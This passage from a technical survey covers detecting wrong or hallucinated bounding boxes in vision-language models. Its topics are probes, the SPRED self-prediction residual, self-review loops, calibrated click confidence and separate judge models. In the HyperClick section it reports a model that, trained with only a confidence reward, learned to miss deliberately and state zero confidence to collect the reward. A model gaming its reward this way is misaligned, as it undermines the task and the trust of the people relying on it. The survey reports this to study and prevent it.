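They also edited the hidden states, removing from every image token the component in the direction of an object's word. This made 83% of InstructBLIP's hallucinated objects disappear from its captions, but only 16% of its correctly described objects. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 86% and 7%. The image tokens thus seem to support hallucinated objects only weakly.

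In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what such methods detect. Captions tend to become less reliable towards the end, so they tested a very simple score, the position of the object's word in the caption. This score uses neither the image nor the word's meaning, but its AUROC averaged 0.797 over six models, compared with 0.762 for internal confidence. The two best methods, which add up the model's attention either to the image or to the earlier words of the caption, reached 0.813 and 0.812.

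The attention methods depend heavily on a word's position in the caption. Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's word, which moved the word earlier, and compared this with replacing those sentences with uninformative text. Position alone explained 93% and 98% of the resulting fall in the two attention scores. Both methods kept most of their performance on LLaVA-1.5-13B when a blank grey image replaced the photograph. When the prompt asked for the smallest objects first, hallucinations came earlier in the caption, and both methods fell to near chance.

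Internal confidence did better in these checks than its average suggests. It is computed only from the image tokens, so a word's position in the caption cannot affect it directly. With a blank image, its performance dropped to chance or below, as expected of a score that depends on the image.

Position may also help other attention scores. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, found that attention is more scattered when a model writes a hallucinated object's word. A linear classifier on this measure had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.77, and one on the similarity between the word and its best-matching image patches had scores of 0.76 to 0.81. Neither measure was among the seven methods Chen and colleagues tested. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) rules out such shortcuts by training a linear classifier on pairs of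 images that differ in one element, so the same word in the same question is correct for one image and wrong for the other.

Caption methods have another drawback for boxes, because they test whether a kind of object is in the image. If a user asks for the dog behind the bench and the model boxes another dog, the word "dog" still matches the image. Cui and colleagues found this weakness in a score that measures attention inside the written box. The score detected hallucinated boxes well when Qwen3-VL-8B listed the objects in COCO images. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.89, depending on the variant, or 0.77 among boxes at similar positions in the list. On errors with referring expressions, it was only 0.55 to 0.61. Most of those wrong boxes surround a real object, which can attract as much attention as the right one.

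### Probes trained on correctness labels

A more direct approach is to train a probe on the model's own mistakes. The developer takes queries with known targets, has the model write a box for each, and stores a hidden state from the same pass. The developer labels boxes with an IoU below 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, then trains a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state. The existence verifier of Ma and colleagues is also effectively a probe on a hidden state, but its labels covered only whether the target was present, so it learned little about wrong boxes.

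Cui and colleagues trained correctness probes on 2,000 labelled queries from RefCOCO and tested them on 1,200 expressions from RefCOCOg. Across six models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.765 to 0.819, well above that of the average token probability. More complex probes didn't help. With 10,000 labels, a small neural network reached 0.787 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.748 on the 7B version, while the linear probe reached 0.822 and 0.778.

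These probes need correct boxes for every training query, and people have to draw new ones for each new kind of image. A probe can also miss errors that were rare in its training data. When Cui and colleagues removed one type of error from the training set, the probes detected that type less well than a method trained without any labels did.

### How SPRED works

That method is SPRED, the self-prediction residual error detector, which Cui and colleagues published in November 2026. It checks whether the written box agrees with a rough box predicted from the hidden state just before the model starts to write. Training uses about 2,000 images with expressions but no correct boxes:

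1. The model writes a box for each training query. The software stores this box and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.
2. A linear map, which Cui and colleagues call the read-out, learns to predict the four coordinates of the model's own box from that hidden state.
3. The model answers each training query twice more, once with the image padded on the left and once with random sampling. A second linear map, the two-teacher probe, learns to predict from a hidden state how much these two boxes differ from the original on average.
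4. For a new query, the model writes a box once. The software computes the read-out box and the residual, u = 1 − IoU(read-out box, written box). The two-teacher probe gives a second number, g, the predicted disagreement.
5. The software standardises both numbers by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds them:

s = z(g) + 0.5 · z(u)

A higher s means the box is more likely to be wrong. The two-teacher probe estimates how unstable the answer is without querying the model again, and the residual shows whether the box lies where the earlier state indicated. Generation with the SPRED check took 1.00 to 1.13 times as long as generation alone on the three models that Cui and colleagues timed.

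The read-out is trained on the model's own boxes, including the wrong ones. A perfect read-out would reproduce every wrong box, and the residual would always be 0. Because the read-out is a simple map and most of its training boxes are correct, it instead learns the usual relation between state and location. A large residual indicates a box that departs from this relation. Training the read-out on correct boxes instead made almost no difference, changing SPRED's AUROC by between −0.009 and 0.004 on four models.

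The read-out is far too inaccurate to replace the written box. On three models, 39% to 47% of the read-out boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the target, compared with 85% to 88% of the written boxes.

In an invented example on a grid from 0 to 1000, the user asks for a screwdriver, which lies at [200, 400, 400, 600]. The model writes a box around a wrench at [600, 400, 800, 600]. The read-out gives [500, 400, 700, 600], a quarter of the way from the wrench to the screwdriver. The written box and the read-out box share an area of 100 × 200 = 20,000 and together cover 60,000, so their IoU is 0.33 and the residual is 0.67.

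Suppose residuals in training had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The standardised residual is then (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.20, or about 0.83. The table compares this box with a loose box around the right object in another photograph.

| Written box | Residual u | z(u) | z(g) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the wrench | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Loose, on the right object | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

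If a person can review only one of the two boxes, the two-teacher probe alone would pick the loose box, while SPRED picks the box on the wrench.

### Which errors SPRED finds

Cui and colleagues ran their main test on 1,200 RefCOCOg expressions for 901 images that they had not used before. They fixed the method before scoring any boxes for these expressions. The six models were the same as in their test of token probabilities. Five of them made 127 to 176 errors each, and the oldest, LLaVA-1.5-7B, made 457.

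Cui and colleagues sorted the errors into three types by their IoU with the target: wrong object (below 0.1), partial overlap (0.1 to 0.3) and wrong extent (0.3 to 0.5). Wrong-object boxes made up 28% to 48% of each model's errors, and about 73% of them covered another annotated object. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the models, for separating each type of error from correct boxes and for separating all errors from all other boxes.

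| Type of error | Two-teacher probe | Residual | SPRED (both combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 0.788 | 0.808 | 0.829 |
| Partial overlap | 0.824 | 0.642 | 0.806 |
| Wrong extent | 0.768 | 0.602 | 0.752 |
| All errors | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.796 |

Adding the residual improves detection of wrong-object boxes but slightly weakens detection of the other errors. Over all errors, the gain of 0.007 is too small to distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.003 to 0.016).

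The same pattern appears when a person reviews the 20% of boxes with the highest scores. With the two-teacher probe alone, the reviewer catches 50.5% of wrong-object boxes and 51.8% of all errors. With SPRED, the reviewer catches 60.7% of wrong-object boxes but only 52.4% of all errors.

Both results can be true because the number of reviews is fixed at about 240 per model, so each box that the residual moves into the review pushes another one out. Over the six models, SPRED caught 42 more wrong-object boxes than the probe alone but 41 fewer errors of other kinds, so the total number of errors found hardly changed.

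On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SPRED caught 52 of the 76 wrong-object boxes, 13 more than the probe alone, but on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it caught only one more than the probe. Cui and colleagues chose the weight of 0.5 using labelled data on two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is. If a wrong-object box has weight c and any other error has weight 1, the pooled counts give a gain of 42c − 41, which is positive when c is above 0.98. Cui and colleagues compute the share of the total error weight caught for each model, average these shares so that each model counts equally, and put the break-even point at about 0.86. With equal error weights, SPRED's advantage by this measure is only 0.006, so it offers little benefit unless wrong-object boxes are clearly worse than other errors.

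They probably do for the robot arm, because it may still pick up the screwdriver even if the box is loose. A tight box matters more for software that measures an object's size from its box, so the two-teacher probe alone would suit it better.

A separate test with three models supports using the residual for grasping. Cui and colleagues asked the models for a point on the object instead of a box, which removes errors of extent, and used the distance between the predicted and written points as the residual. Adding this residual raised the AUROC for all errors by 0.035 on average, with gains of 0.070 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.020 on Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.015 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

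SPRED did about as well as the correctness probe trained on 2,000 labels, with an AUROC for all errors that was 0.012 higher on average. It helped most where labels were scarce. When both methods trained on the same 250 queries, SPRED had the higher average on all six models, even though it used no labels. Adding the residual to six probes trained on 2,000 labelled queries also raised their AUROC for wrong-object boxes by 0.026 to 0.049.

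SPRED can also find some errors that repeated answers miss. Among boxes that stayed in place through all seven repeats, its AUROC was between 0.748 and 0.870, depending on the model. On another list of 1,152 queries, SPRED, which takes one pass, beat disagreement among repeats, which takes eight, by 0.078 on Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.070 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The two methods showed no detectable difference on the two Qwen2.5-VL models.

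### What the residual measures

The residual could be large simply because some boxes are in unusual places. To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced each query's read-out box with another query's. The AUROC for wrong-object boxes fell from 0.808 to between 0.545 and 0.626, so most of the signal comes from the query's own hidden state.

When the model boxes the wrong object, the read-out tends to be shifted from the written box towards the right object. A regression estimated this shift at about 25% of the distance to the target (95% interval 21% to 29%), compared with about 6% towards the nearest other object of the target's class. The hidden state before writing therefore seems to contain some evidence for the right object even when the model boxes another.

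Cui and colleagues also looked at queries where the model gave a clearly different box after they padded the image. The new box tended to move in the direction of the read-out, even when the new box was also wrong. This suggests that the read-out reflects an alternative answer that the model can give after a small change to the image. The read-out doesn't reliably locate that answer, since it was nearer to the new box than to the old one in only 29% to 55% of these cases.

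A stricter test compares how well a model's errors can be predicted from its own hidden states and from another model's. If its own hidden states are no better, the signal may only reflect the difficulty of the query, rather than information specific to that model's mistakes. For example, an expression may fit two people almost equally well, or a crowded photograph may cause many models to make mistakes.

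Cui and colleagues replaced the model's own residual with the average residual of the other five models on the same query. Over seven probes, the average residual improved detection of wrong-object boxes 1.01 times as much as the model's own did, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.30. Much of the signal therefore concerns the query, so the improvement is only weak evidence of self-knowledge.

The comparison favours the other models because an average of five residuals contains less noise than a single one. With the residual of just one other model, the two-teacher probe gained 0.032, compared with 0.042 with the model's own residual. Four of the six models belong to the Qwen family, so some of what they share may come from similar training rather than from the query.

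Faulty annotations may explain part of the shared signal. Another dataset, Ref-L4, re-checked some of the queries on two of the other test lists. It found faulty annotations behind 32% and 38% of the wrong-object errors on these queries. If the annotated box is on the wrong person, every model that finds the right one is marked wrong, so the query looks difficult for all of them.

Cui and colleagues also give evidence that the signal is partly specific to the model. They collected 559 cases in which one model answered a query correctly and another boxed the wrong object. A score that depended only on the query would be the same for both models, so it would identify the erring model half the time. The residual identified it in 60.8% of cases (95% interval 54.3% to 67.4%), and in 63.7% of 406 cases on another list.

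This is better than chance but far from reliable for telling which model is wrong. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation on new data. Cui and colleagues cautiously interpret the residual as a second reading of the object and "not knowledge private to the model", which fits both results.

A signal about the query can be as useful to an operator as one about the model, because the operator can use either to send a doubtful box to review. The model's own residual takes much less compute to obtain than those of five other models. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a conventional detector could not replace the residual. Disagreement between the written box and the top choice of a small version of Grounding DINO added almost nothing to the two-teacher probe (0.001), while the residual added 0.057 more.

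### Where the method is likely to fail

SPRED needs the model's hidden states, so an operator who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

Small targets are a second obstacle. On RefCOCO, the centre of the read-out box is typically off by 7% to 8% of the image side. If the wrench and the screwdriver are small and close together, this error can be larger than the distance between them. Cui and colleagues found that the residual helps less as targets get narrower. They also found that it is unlikely to help when more than half of the written boxes are narrower than twice the read-out's error, which is about 15% of the image side on RefCOCO. They derived this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

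The rule matters outside the RefCOCO collections. At most 1.5% of RefCOCO boxes are that narrow, compared with 60% to 67% on Objects365, a collection of photographs with many small objects, and 54% to 59% on satellite and aerial images. Among narrow targets in these other collections, adding the residual lowered the AUROC for all errors by 0.032. The tiny objects in *GroundingME* would probably cause the same problem.

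The method must also be retrained for new kinds of images. A read-out trained on RefCOCO added little on Objects365, even for large objects. Retraining doesn't require correct boxes, but it requires a large set of typical images and expressions. Even after retraining, SPRED's AUROC on Objects365 was only 0.692 to 0.762. As with other error scores, a guaranteed threshold also requires labelled examples from the new setting.

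These results come from queries whose target is in the image. The supplement to Cui and colleagues' paper describes hallucinated boxes in the COCO listing experiment, but it reports that experiment's scores for attention, token probabilities and list position, not for SPRED. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) treats absent targets as a separate detection problem. It studies questions about objects edited out of the image, and its signals come from models that route each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks.

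SPRED's result for an absent query may depend on why nothing in the image fits. With a borrowed expression, the hidden state may not clearly indicate any location. The read-out would then tend towards an average box near the middle of the image, and a hallucinated box elsewhere would have a large residual. With an altered expression, the hidden state may clearly indicate the object that the original expression described. If the model boxes that object, the box would match the read-out and the residual would be small.

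An existence probe like that of Ma and colleagues could catch most boxes for borrowed expressions, but it would probably miss many altered expressions, as their verifier did. A box on the object that an altered expression originally described might therefore pass both the probe and SPRED. Adding the probe to SPRED would take one more forward pass, because Ma and colleagues read the state from a prompt that doesn't ask for a box.

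## Asking the model to review its own box

A review needs only the model's answers, so unlike a probe it doesn't require access to hidden states. After the model writes a box, the software prompts the model to check whether the box is right. The software can pass the box back as four numbers, draw it on the image or supply a crop of the region. The model then keeps, changes or withdraws the box, and the process can repeat until the model keeps its answer or a limit is reached.

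Suppose the robot's model has boxed the wrench instead of the screwdriver. To correct this, it has to detect that the box is wrong, identify the error (the object inside is a wrench) and repair the answer, either by finding the screwdriver or by reporting that there is none. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) separately measures how well a model explains an error and how well it boxes the region that shows it. The model receives an image and a sentence that usually contains an error. The test covers 5,606 sentences, and the mismatched pairs come from other captioning and image-generating models, so the model is reviewing other models' work. GPT-5 graded the explanations from 0 to 100.

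| Model | Explanation | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 | Explanation score on sentences without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 17.4% | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 22.8% | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 12.1% | 74 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 | 10.3% | 82 |

GPT-5 scored highest at explaining errors, though it was also the grader, and it boxed the evidence correctly only about one time in six. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 35,000 annotated pairs, its box accuracy rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, but its explanation score rose only from 54 to 58. The last column suggests that models more inclined to report errors do worse when there are none. The two 8B models explained errors worse but did better on error-free cases, as one would expect of models that seldom report an error.

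### The 2024 experiments on naming regions

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested self-correction on the reverse of drawing a box. The model saw a marked region and had to name what was in it. The region always contained something, so the model could neither refuse correctly nor put a box in the wrong place. The tests used 100 images each from COCO and ADE20k, a collection of crowded scenes, and compared three kinds of feedback:

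- **Plain self-correction.** The prompt tells the model to review and refine its answer.
- **A yes/no check.** In a separate call, the same model sees the region cropped or marked and answers whether the name fits. If it answers "no", the software passes this on and asks for another name.
- **Error-free feedback.** Software that knows the right name tells the model whether its answer is correct.

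The table shows accuracy in percent at the start and after the last round. Plain self-correction ran for three rounds. The other two ran for five, except with GPT-4V, where they ran for three.

| Model and dataset | Start | Plain self-correction | Yes/no check | Error-free feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ADE20k | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA, ADE20k | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
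| CogVLM, ADE20k | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V, ADE20k | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 36.3 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| ViP-LLaVA, COCO | 37.3 | 31.1 | 40.4 | 52.5 |
| CogVLM, COCO | 14.8 | 15.9 | 18.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4V, COCO | 40.9 | 32.8 | 45.4 | 57.8 |

Plain self-correction made the answers worse in seven of the eight cases. The yes/no check improved them in all eight, by up to 4.5 points, even though the model was checking its own answers. The narrower question made errors easier to notice. On ADE20k, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score for spotting its own errors was 51.1 with plain self-correction and 61.7 with the check on a cropped region. CogVLM's score rose from 21.9 to 40.7.

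The gains from error-free feedback are an upper limit that no real system can reach, because the software stops the loop as soon as the model happens to give the right name, so some of the gain comes from extra guesses. Some models also often failed to correct their answers even when Liao and colleagues told them the right name. On ADE20k, LLaVA-1.5 reached 94.8% accuracy with this help, but ViP-LLaVA reached only 75.0% and CogVLM 77.0%.

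### Drawing the box and asking for a better one

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) drew Qwen3-VL-4B's box on the image in red, told the model to look for errors and asked for a corrected box. They did this twice in a row. All 505 test queries had a target. The untrained model located 79.6% of the targets with its first box and 17.0% with its last.

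They then trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate corrections of its own mistakes, with explanations written by a larger teacher model. In the second, they used GRPO with a reward based on how much the final box overlapped the target. The table gives the percentage of targets located under different rules for choosing among the three boxes.

| Box that the software keeps | After imitation | After GRPO as well |
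|---|---|---|
| The first, without review | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| The last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| The one at which the answer stops moving | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The first one the model accepts, with a "yes" probability of at least 0.5 | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| The one with the highest "yes" probability | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| The best one, chosen with the correct answer | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Only the rule in the last row beats the first box, and using it requires knowing where the target is. In an earlier version of the paper, Tripathy and Krishnan reported only such best-box scores and concluded that the loop worked. They now recommend that papers on iterative localisation report scores for the first box, the best usable rule and the best box together.

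The model's judgement was too weak to pick out the good boxes. Its "yes" probability had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the actual IoU. After GRPO, choosing the box with the highest "yes" probability found the best of the three for 84.6% of queries, but the first box was the best for 90%.

The model also failed to repair its boxes. In another test, the researchers replaced the drawn box with the correct one, but the average IoU of the next box rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 after imitation training, and from 0.67 to 0.68 after GRPO. When they drew a wrong box instead, the averages fell to 0.55 and 0.61. They conclude that the model reacts to the presence of a drawn box and not to its content. The drop with the wrong box counts against the strong form of that claim, since only the content had changed. Still, the model clearly made little use of a correct hint.

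These results come from one small model and 2,400 training queries. A larger model or a separately trained judge might do better, as Tripathy and Krishnan point out.

### Training the second look

Asking a model to review its own answer can help when the model has learned to use what it sees. Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, had models point at items in tables and charts, such as the cell containing "11". After each attempt, the software returned a 200×200-pixel crop centred on the chosen point, which was marked with a red dot. The model then either gave a new point or stopped.

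Prompting alone did not improve accuracy. On four kinds of query and image that differed from the training data, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average accuracy fell from 6.0% to 4.5% when it was asked to review its point, and the 7B version's stayed at 8.8%. On three of the four kinds, the 3B model repeated an earlier point in 69% to 86% of runs when reviewing.

Tang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate successful corrections, then continued with GRPO. The main difficulty was teaching the model to correct mistakes without also teaching it to make them. They therefore updated the model only on a randomly chosen later part of each run, and started some runs from stored failures. They also rewarded points that moved closer to the target. Tripathy and Krishnan had met the same difficulty when their training examples started from artificially shifted boxes, which taught the model to write poor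 first boxes.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO for a single answer | 30.1 | 70.2 |
| GRPO with reviews | 40.0 | 73.2 |
| Full method | 45.7 | 78.4 |

Here the model decides when to stop, so the gains do not depend on knowing the correct answer. But they don't all come from reviewing. A 3B model trained with stored failures alone learned to stop after its first point without reviewing it, yet it reached 42.6%. So most of the 15.6-point gain over single-answer training could come from better first answers, although the full method's accuracy also rose over successive turns.

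The crop may explain part of the difference from the red-box experiment, because it focuses on what lies at the chosen point. Seeing the image again also mattered in *ReGround* (2026), which trains models to diagnose errors in multi-step visual reasoning. Without that second look, its training data brought negligible gains.

Neither loop tested whether a model would withdraw its box, since every query had a target in the image. Wu and Zhang's consistency check made most models refuse more queries whose target was absent, but its prompt points out a specific conflict rather than asking for a general review.

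### A confidence stated with each click

The model can also review its box by writing a single confidence score along with its answer. This takes no extra call, and the model always judges its own answer. Without special training, the score is a poor guide. Stated confidence was the weakest family of scores in the comparison by Kumar and colleagues.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to state a better one. Their method, HyperClick, defines the confidence that each click on a screenshot should have. For a click at (x, y) inside a target box centred on (μₓ, μᵧ), it is

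C = exp(−½ · [(x − μₓ)²/σₓ² + (y − μᵧ)²/σᵧ²]),

where σₓ and σᵧ are a quarter of the box's width and height. Outside the box, C is 0. On a button 80 pixels wide, a click at the centre has a target confidence of 1, a click 20 pixels to the right has 0.61, and a click just inside the right edge has 0.14.

GRPO then adds three rewards: 1 for the required format, 1 for a click inside the box, and 1 − (stated confidence − C)² for the confidence. A central click with a confidence of 1 earns 3, a miss with a confidence of 0 earns 2, and a miss with a confidence of 1 earns 1. The click reward is needed because, with the confidence reward alone, the model learned to miss and state a confidence of 0, which earns the full confidence reward. Its accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 was then 2.1%, compared with 93.7% with all three rewards and 92.3% without the confidence reward.

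Zhang and colleagues grouped clicks by stated confidence and measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the error was 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.249 for the HyperClick model trained from it. Two versions of UI-TARS had errors of 0.589 and 0.481.

Some of this improvement comes from better clicking, since accuracy rose from 26.8% to 48.2%. If Qwen2.5-VL was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 0.268 + 0.631 = 0.90. With that confidence and HyperClick's accuracy, the error would be about 0.42, so higher accuracy alone could explain over half of the reduction.

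An error of 0.249 is still large. Part of it may come from the training target, which gives a low value to correct clicks near a button's edge. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the model's score as a way of ranking clicks, not as a probability. But calibration error is a poor test of ranking. A model that gave every click a score of 0.48 would have an error near 0, even though its scores would not separate good clicks from bad ones.

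The formula extends to absent targets, where every click would have a target confidence of 0. The published reward assumes an annotated target, so whether a model would learn this remains open.

### A smaller model that scores the evidence

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, gave the judging to a different model. The answering model responds to a question about an image and supplies the crops it examined. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B then reads the question, the image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer, and produces three scores:

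- **Correctness:** whether the answer is right.
- **Localisation:** whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image. In training, they had to contain at least 75% of the annotated region on average.
- **Coherence:** whether the answer fits what the crops show.

The final confidence is 0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × localisation + 0.1 × coherence. Gemma learned only from answers by Pixel-Reasoner, an open model, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach also used Gemma to judge o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the results for o3. Each figure is the percentage of questions that the system could answer while keeping its error rate within a limit, averaged over seven limits from 1% to 30%.

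| Test | Untrained yes/no judge | Judge trained on correctness only | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, small details in large photographs | 65.1 | 61.0 | 70.8 |
| HR-Bench-8k, very large photographs | 56.3 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, including diagrams and aerial images | 4.8 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| VizWiz, questions from blind users | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12.4 |
| AdVQA, questions written to mislead models | 30.6 | 33.3 | 36.5 |

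The gain over the correctness-only judge comes mainly from checking the location, not from more computation, since both trained judges make one call to the same kind of model. With Pixel-Reasoner's answers, adding the localisation score raised average coverage over the five tests from 24.1% to 27.0%, and adding coherence as well left it at 27.0%.

The judge adds $0.007 to the $1.85 cost of 100 answers, while measuring agreement among five answers costs $9.83. The agreement method gave higher average coverage than the judge on V* Bench (77.2% against 72.0%) and slightly higher on HR-Bench-8k, but much lower on MME-RealWorld-Lite (4.0% against 18.1%) and VizWiz (1.6% against 6.6%).

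SIEVES judges answers to questions, and its crops only have to contain the relevant region. A similar judge for boxes would need examples of wrong-object and hallucinated boxes, and a stricter measure of fit if box size matters.

### What agreement is worth

A judge's approval is useful only if the judge approves right boxes more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds that an accepted box is right = odds before review × P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong)

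If the judge misreads the image in the same way as the answering model, it accepts the wrong box too. P(accept | wrong) is then high, so the judge's acceptance is only weak evidence that the box is correct.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) compared how often models accepted their own wrong answers to questions about medical images with how often they accepted other models' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed, the odds that HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B would accept a wrong answer were 4.36 times as high when the answer was its own (95% interval 3.63 to 5.25).

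In an invented example, a model draws 100 boxes, 80 of them right. It and a second model then judge the boxes, and both accept 90% of the right ones. The second model accepts 30% of the wrong boxes. If the same ratio held for boxes, the first model's odds of accepting a wrong box would be 4.36 times as high, so it would accept 65% of them.

| Judge | Accepted boxes | Share of accepted boxes that are right | Rejected boxes |
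|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72 right, 6 wrong | 92% | 8 right, 14 wrong |
| The answering model | 72 right, 13 wrong | 85% | 8 right, 7 wrong |

Without review, 80% of the boxes are right. Self-review helps a little, but more than half of the boxes the model rejects are right.

The residuals measured by Cui and colleagues suggest that many queries are difficult for several models at once, so another model's review of the box is not necessarily independent.

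### The same judge or a different one

*PROVE* (2026), another study of medical questions, detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.821 when another model did the judging and 0.726 when models judged themselves. Much of this gap could reflect a stronger judge, because the outside judge was always GPT-5.4, which was also the best at judging itself (0.801, against 0.642 to 0.648 for Claude, Gemini and Qwen). Every model did worst on its own outputs, which is better evidence for shared mistakes.

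A fair comparison would hold the judge's strength and compute fixed and change only whose answers it reviews. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses a suitable design for text-only models, testing each judge on its own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. None of the box studies described here makes this comparison with equal compute.

Generating more answers might also be a better use of compute than any review. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) found that, for models trained with reinforcement learning, taking the most common of several answers to a geometry question worked better than having the model judge the answers and pick one. With boxes, however, a majority vote can select a wrong answer if the model repeats the same error.

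### When judging is easier than locating

The case for self-review is that a model may be able to recognise a wrong box even if it could not avoid writing it. The yes/no gates support this for absent objects, but they do not test whether a box is in the right place.

Tests with boxes from a detector come closer. In *Zero-Shot Referring Expression Comprehension via Vison-Language True/False Verification*, Liu and Hu (2025) had a VLM judge each candidate box separately as true or false. This located targets better than asking the model to choose among the same boxes. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (2025) reports that true/false judgments do better even than a majority vote over several choices. The format matters, however. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, choosing from a list of coordinates located more targets than answering true/false questions.

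These judges also review a detector's proposals, so they are less likely to repeat the mistake that produced the box. When Qwen3-VL-4B judged its own boxes, its answers were barely related to the boxes' quality.

Training may narrow this gap. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that text-only models trained to check their own solutions became much better at doing so, and could also check another model's solutions. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trained one VLM to introduce, detect and correct errors in captions, which improved the model's detection of wrong attributes and relations. The paper leaves referring expressions to future work.

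### Correct boxes that fail the review

A reviewer that rejects too many boxes turns correct ones into refusals. Tripathy and Krishnan found that their model's average "yes" probability was only about 0.40, although most of the boxes were right. Their system asked for a new box after a rejection, so they do not count refusals, but their accuracy scores show the minimum number of correct boxes the model rejected. After imitation training, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 69.3% when the software kept the first box with a "yes" probability of at least 0.5. The model must therefore have rejected a correct first box for at least 10.3% of the queries, or about 13% of all correct first boxes. A system that refused after each rejection would have lost them all. After GRPO, the minimum is about 5%.

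The designer has to decide what the software does when the model judges every candidate box false. In *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, the software has the model choose one anyway. This can save a correct box that the model wrongly rejected, but it guarantees a hallucinated box whenever the target is absent. Liu and Hu note that their version can abstain instead. The robot's software would need that option, because otherwise the gripper would still go to the cup, the pen or the wrench after the model had correctly rejected all three.
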